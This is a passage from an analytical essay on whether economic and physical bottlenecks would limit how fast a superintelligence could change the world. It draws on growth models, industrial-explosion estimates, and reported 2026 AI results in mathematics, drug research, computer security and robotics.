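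The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. When σ is very large, they are like two brands of the same petrol. In a standard model, if thinking starts with a share *p* of all income and its quantity grows by a factor *X* while nothing else changes, output grows by a factor

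*Y* = (*p* · *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − *p*)^(σ/(σ−1)).

If σ is 1/2, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*X*).

This is Amdahl's law again, with shares of income instead of shares of time. Each doubling of thinking adds less than the one before. If thinking initially accounts for a third of all income, the first doubling raises output by 20%, the second by another 11%, and the third by another 6%.

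When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of thinking raises output only by a factor of (1/(1 − *p*))^(σ/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this formula to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and they assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, makes up a third. They also consider a future in which machines do 95% of tasks. The table shows how many times larger output could become in each case if the automated work became infinitely productive.

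| Elasticity σ | Software only | All cognitive work | All but 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 1/2 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 3/4 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, so on their assumptions infinitely productive cognitive work would make the economy less than a fifth larger. At a σ of 1 there is no such limit, but the other inputs still matter. Multiplying the amount of thinking by *X* then multiplies output by *X*^*p*, so a thousand times as much thinking would produce ten times as much output if *p* is a third.

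Most estimates of how easily machines and workers replace each other are below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ for tasks should be lower still. They also point out that the share of US business income spent on computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace everything else, that share should be growing.

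This is good evidence about past computers, which did a limited range of tasks for people who did the rest, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence. How easily one thing can replace another depends partly on what people know. For example, farmers who learn to grow crops with less water make water less of a bottleneck without increasing the supply. A superintelligence should be good at finding substitutes.

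Jones and Tonetti also model how growth might change as automation produces new ideas, which allow further automation. They build on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which bottlenecks can hold growth back, but growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in production and research.

In one version of the newer model, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. This is close to the no-effect claim. In another version, machines improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop describing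 the real world at some point.

Even the slower version does not stay slow for ever. Let Φ be the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation, and *n* the growth rate of the population. If Φ is below 1 and the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, yearly growth eventually settles at

Φ*n* / (1 − Φ).

If Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1% a year, the economy's growth rate very slowly approaches 19% a year. In the computer version, Φ is about 2, so growth never settles at a steady rate.

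These are preliminary figures from a draft, and they depend on estimates of how many tasks machines have already taken over. Jones and Tonetti got those estimates by asking ChatGPT, and call this a "heroic measurement". Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Both sides agree that growth depends on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks.

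### Whether the slow steps would stay slow

Amdahl's law can also include improvements to the slow steps. If everything except thinking becomes *r* times faster, the speed-up is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*r* + *p*/*s*).

In the ten-year project with two years of theory and eight of experiments and building, finishing the theory instantly saves two years, but halving the time for the rest saves four. A superintelligence in a hurry would therefore put most of its thinking into speeding up the slow steps. Anyone who argues that those steps will stay as slow as they are now has to explain why the superintelligence would fail to speed them up.

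Vinge told Benford that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure, in which case they would not have to wait for people to build things. He also suggested that some seemingly immovable barriers might be misconceptions. He thought new technology would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it, even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. In reply to More, he repeated that he expected a very fast transition, but said he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

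The examples from Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that Vinge was right about some kinds of adoption. Many more people used ChatGPT's thinking models as soon as the software chose the model for them, and no law or institution had to change. Air traffic control is different because the old system has to keep aircraft apart while engineers install the new one, and many organisations have to agree on the change. A superintelligence could plan the change better, but it might still have to wait for those organisations to agree.

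Experiments may be easier to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI is more likely than not to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. If experiments were the bottleneck, AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most useful ones and analysing the results. They could also learn more from existing data and replace some experiments with simulations, as engineers already do when they calculate whether a bridge will stand instead of building several to test. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which would have taken an enormous amount of laboratory work to measure.

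The paper estimates that making a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort if progress depended only on thinking. It raises this to ten-thousandfold to allow for experiments and equipment. AI could easily supply that much, because even in a conservative scenario its research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches that of humans.

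Extra thinking cannot make up for slow experiments. If thinking takes half the time and experiments take the rest, making the thinking 1,000 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.998, and making it ten million times faster raises that to just under 2. The conclusion that civilisation would not speed up therefore depends on how many experiments the machines could replace or shorten. A good enough simulation of the human body might replace many drug trials, but until one existed, finding out what a drug does to people over ten years would take ten years.

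The Forethought paper also argues that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. This is true of knowledge, but weak links can exist between fields too. For example, new mathematical theorems would probably not help people live longer without new medicines.

Decisions by people and institutions may be the hardest steps to speed up, but the world would still change if they stayed slow. The paper describes a scenario in which all the events of the century after 1925 happen in a decade, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. But people would not think or deliberate ten times faster just because technology advanced ten times faster. The paper suggests that a closer comparison is a century of ordinary technological change during which everyone is awake for only an hour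 and forty minutes a day. A slow legislature can delay a power station that needs its permission, but it will also be late in responding to anything that can go ahead without it.

### Robots that build robots

More made an exception for advanced robots because they could speed up construction itself. At present, a company that buys more machines usually needs more people to run them, and the number of people grows slowly. If robots and AI could do those people's jobs, factories could produce their own workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give this as one of the main reasons to think growth could become about ten times faster. More output would pay for more artificial workers, which would produce more output and more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu also review nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production.

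Writers at Forethought and elsewhere call the result an industrial explosion. In the simplest version, a set of mines, power stations and factories takes *T* years to build a complete copy of itself, and all its output goes into copying. If it grows continuously, it doubles every 0.69*T* years. If *T* is one year, it would double about every eight months.

Real industries depend on each other in more complicated ways. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, growing about a thousandfold in a decade. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* describes the method, which uses government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how fast all the equipment could reproduce itself once human labour was no longer a limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part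 3* also allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and older production methods, and estimates that the economy could at best double every four to eight months.

These calculations still include bottlenecks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates how long the equipment in each industry takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it needs from other industries. The slowest industry limits the growth of the whole economy, and with current technology that industry is energy. Even so, an economy limited by how quickly its power stations can produce enough to replace themselves could grow far faster than one limited by the number of people.

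Binder's figures describe what an automated economy could do, but the world would first have to build one. The Forethought paper predicts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help make the first capable robots. It also predicts that robots will get cheaper as companies make more of them, as solar panels did. The price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has fallen on average by about a quarter with each doubling of capacity.

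Governments could also refuse permission for the mines and power stations. According to Forethought's podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, his estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even with heavy regulation, and competition would make it hard for anyone to keep growth low. A country that held back would fall far behind a rival within a few years. But a ban would stop construction rather than slow it, and the estimate does not prove that every government would choose growth.

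Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten, comforting a patient with dementia, or playing professional sport. If people want these services as well as manufactured goods, the services will hold back the growth of an economy that serves people, but they would not hold back a robot mine. A superintelligence that wanted only more machines could leave those tasks undone and keep doubling its industry. People might then see little change in their schools and hospitals for several years, until the machines' waste heat or demand for land and energy began to affect them.

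Faster construction would also make thinking more valuable. In 1998, Bostrom argued that a world with nanotechnology but no superintelligence could build almost anything, but that designing complex machines and medical instruments would become the slow step. Vinge agreed and thought progress in such a world would level off. So if robots removed the bottleneck in building, a superintelligence could make much more difference than it would in today's economy.

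### What a single discovery could do

The weak-link models describe the average pace of growth, and history can change course without much change in that average. The Conversable Economist article points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and computers transformed people's lives during that time without lastingly changing the growth rate. The atomic bomb didn't lastingly change it either, although it changed the consequences of a war between great powers. The article also suggests that AI's effects on health could matter more than its effects on growth, if research gave people now alive several more decades of healthy life.

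Weak links can also make a harmful discovery more dangerous. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. For example, criminals could use an AI that is superhuman at programming to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

If σ is 1/2 and an economy has ten equally important inputs, making one input ten times more plentiful raises output by about 10%, but cutting one to a tenth lowers output by 47%. A superintelligence could therefore do little good by improving only one input, but enormous harm by ruining one.

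A harmful discovery may also skip many of the steps that slow a useful one. A new vaccine needs trials, approval, factories and people willing to take it, whereas a new virus that has begun to spread copies itself and infects people without their consent. Making the virus would still take laboratory work, which would slow an attacker too, but one success might be enough. If a superintelligence could help with both the virus and the vaccine, the bottlenecks would mostly delay the vaccine.

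## What AI discoveries have changed so far, and how fast

If bottlenecks decide how fast a discovery changes the world, discoveries that need only a computer should take effect faster than those that need trials, factories or permission. AI systems have begun to make major discoveries, so events in 2026 allow a partial test of this prediction.

These systems fall well short of a bootstrapped superintelligence. People chose their problems and decided what to publish, and the systems failed more often than they succeeded. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics. The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. He still thought theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

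Very little time has passed, too. Physicists took 31 years to get from Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus in 1911 to the first nuclear reactor in 1942, so seeing no effects a few weeks after a new theorem is almost no evidence about its eventual impact. Large effects from today's systems would be more informative, because a far more capable system doing similar work would presumably change even more, which would cast serious doubt on the claim that humans would be unaffected. If the effects have been small, today's systems may simply be too weak or too new.

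### Theorems without immediate uses

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the proof had passed several checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

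The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, doubts that the proof will change many people's lives or lead directly to new technology. Its first effect is to confirm hundreds of results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis. But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so people could use those results before the proof. For example, a 1976 test for whether a number is prime is certain to be correct only if a broader version of the hypothesis is true. Alpöge and Claude proved that version as well, but the proof does not make the test any faster. Yates compares the hypothesis to the structure of the atom before nuclear power, when nobody could foresee its uses.

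The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October looked more practical, because it came with a new algorithm and contradicted what most experts believed. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's algorithm, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), needs roughly

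2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps, where *C* is a constant, leaving aside a less important factor. A Claude model found a similar result independently, which Anthropic published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed share of *n*, and the hypothesis is false. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If *C* is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, it equals 1 at 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every combination. It falls to a half only at about 10⁷⁷ variables, not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

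Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better of the algorithm's two versions simply tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, calls such methods "galactic algorithms" and traces them to the way theorists define efficiency, which depends on how the number of steps grows as problems get ever larger. The mathematician Jack Edmonds, who proposed such a definition in 1965, warned that applying it rigidly could hold back useful methods.

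In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. The new algorithm also doesn't help with problems such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

OpenAI's October release also included a way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with *n*³ for the method taught in schools. Training an AI consists largely of such multiplications, so a practical improvement could be very valuable. But earlier record methods, which needed about *n*^2.37 steps, are useful only for tables far too large for any computer, and a smaller exponent doesn't guarantee that the new method avoids this limitation.

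### More ideas than people can check

In mathematics, understanding a proof is increasingly slower than finding it. McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that nobody has read all of the Riemann proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, who wants his colleagues to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it well.

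AI can help with this step too. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted about a month after OpenAI's. Mazor and Pass came up with the main ideas themselves but used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and try out constructions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have also worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

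In the laboratory sciences, the evidence comes mainly from surveys and records of how scientists use AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. In a 45-hour week, that saving would let them do about 18% more work, before subtracting the time they spend checking the AI's work. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking.

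Scientists still have to wait for experiments, despite the time saved. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall cautions in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google also makes and sells the AI it was studying.

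Two other AI companies published similar studies in November. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji examined over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though they had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan and were presumably optimistic already.

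Anthropic analysed 207,000 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026). Its researchers estimated that present AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every non-physical step could multiply it by 15 or 16, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Both estimates describe scenarios and are not forecasts. Under the simplest version of Amdahl's law, a sixteenfold limit would mean that physical steps make up about 6% of the work. Physical steps make up much more of the work in biology and chemistry, where laboratory work limits the gains, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out.

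A longer list of hypotheses can still be useful if AI helps scientists choose the best ones. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that choosing what to test becomes the main problem when reasoning is abundant, and that a dull simulation may deserve priority if its result would settle many later questions. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) says AI can improve the next experiment by comparing a hypothesis with far more past experiments than any scientist could. But Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that about half of the scientists in the Google survey said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. A laboratory that uses its limited time on predictable experiments may get more results without making more important discoveries.

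Scientific publishing is under similar pressure. On 1 October, arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", according to its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of whether discovery has accelerated.

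### Medicine still waits for patients

AI has already shortened the early part of drug research. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did in hours work that typically takes a team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision.

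But trials take up most of the time before a drug reaches patients. Human testing of a new drug commonly takes six years or more, and when a disease progresses slowly, it takes longer to find out whether a treatment works. Trials for the advanced form of dry macular degeneration have typically followed patients for a year or two. Codreanu told Gamble that he expects people to still be needed to validate results in the short and medium term, however good the models become.

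Still, the time from idea to patient depends partly on people's choices. In 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days, and American regulators authorised it that December. Governments paid for factories before they knew the vaccine worked, tens of thousands of people volunteered for trials, and the virus was so widespread that the results came quickly. Few of these conditions apply to a drug for a rare disease.

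AI could also increase the number of new drugs without shortening trials. About one in ten drugs that enter human testing reaches the market. If AI raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, though patients would still wait years for the first of them.

Regulators are allowing AI into medicine in stages. In October, Utah let an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A service with ten patients a day would reach the final stage in 50 days. Regulators can therefore move fairly quickly when the risk is low and mistakes show up early, but this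 pace would be much harder to justify for a cancer drug.

### Security, where little had to be built

Effects came much faster in computer security, where a discovery can become an attack or a repair without trials or factories. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government beforehand, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

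Institutions reacted anyway. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

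They could react quickly because most of the slow work was already finished. Governments had feared for years that quantum computers would break existing cryptography, and the US standards agency spent eight years choosing replacements before publishing the first in 2024. The new weaknesses do not affect those replacements. Without the replacements, cryptographers would have had to design and test new methods while the old ones were in doubt. Even so, two of the world's most advanced technology companies need months to finish the switch, and organisations with older equipment will probably need years.

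Ordinary software flaws show what happens when finding a problem is much faster than fixing it. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, but at that rate, doubling the number of flaws also doubles the number of attacks to prepare for.

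VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Many maintainers are volunteers, who have to understand each flaw and make sure the repair doesn't break anything else.

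Researchers using AI models from OpenAI and Google found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Word leaked before the repairs were ready, and in October PHP's makers had to rush to finish them. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The repairs came out on 21 October. Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. The discovery disrupted major websites within days, and defenders contained most of the damage almost as fast.

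Attackers are also using AI more widely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. In Japan, organisations reported 830 breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is nearly eight times the spring's daily rate, though AI was probably not involved in all of the breaches.

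These attacks only required AI to make a known skill more widely available, not to discover anything new. That was enough because many organisations had relied, perhaps without realising it, on a shortage of skilled attackers. A superintelligence could also have large effects by doing familiar things at a scale nobody had prepared for.

### Robots and the physical steps

Experiments and construction are slow partly because people have to do them by hand, and engineers are trying to automate that work. On 10 November, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts with a 96% success rate. That may be good enough for a job where someone can correct the occasional mistake. But if an experiment needed 20 consecutive steps, each with a 96% chance of success and no retries, the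 robot would complete it only 44% of the time.

General-purpose language models are less reliable at controlling robots, which they weren't designed to do. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the AI testing company Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

Laboratories are harder to automate than warehouses. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, that animal experiments are much harder to automate, and that the equipment can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. If robots became cheap and reliable enough to run most experiments, the backlog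 of untested ideas that scientists now report could yield discoveries.

### What would count for or against the no-effect claim

How quickly a discovery takes effect seems to depend mostly on the steps that must follow the idea. Those steps also seem to mostly determine when the evidence to settle the question will arrive, which could be within months for software but might take a decade for medicine.

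| Activity | What remains after the idea | Would count against the no-effect claim | Would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Understanding the proof and finding a use for it | A new algorithm that solves large practical problems far faster | Decades of theorems with no practical use |
| Software and cryptography | Writing, testing and installing changes | AI-found weaknesses force lasting changes in banking or communications | Defenders keep up, and services continue much as before |
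| Medicine | Laboratory tests, trials and approval | Several times as many effective drugs reach patients each year | The number of new drugs stays the same despite far better AI |
| Industry | Building factories, power stations and robots | Robots build most new robots, and output doubles every year or two | Construction stays as slow as it is now, even with capable robots |

AI discoveries in security have already changed governments' plans and disrupted major websites, which is some evidence against the claim that humans would be unaffected. But these discoveries haven't changed how people live. A discovered weakness that forced banks to suspend electronic payments for weeks would be much stronger evidence.

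Fortnow's best candidate for a mathematical discovery with large practical effects is a practical algorithm showing that P = NP. With one, a computer that can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem could also quickly find a solution. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he writes that such an algorithm would "optimize everything" and help to cure diseases. He believes that P does not equal NP and doesn't expect to see a proof either way in his lifetime. One reader replied that this prediction is hard to defend because AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months. Fortnow also points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, in which case solving the most famous open problem in computer science would not change what engineers do.

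Even a practical algorithm might do harm first, because it would break much of today's cryptography. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, doubts that civilisation would get through that period without serious damage. Medical benefits would come later, because a computer cannot quickly check whether a drug is safe in people, and someone would still have to run the trials.

Economic growth is the broadest measure but among the slowest. The US government will not publish its first estimate of output for the last three months of 2026 until 2027, and one good quarter would prove little. Income per person has grown at around 2% a year for about a century and a half. If it grew by 5% a year or more for several years, the no-effect claim would be very hard to defend. If growth stayed near 2% for a decade after machines had surpassed people at nearly all intellectual work, that would be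 good evidence that bottlenecks can hold back even a superintelligence, at least while it depends on people for the slow steps.
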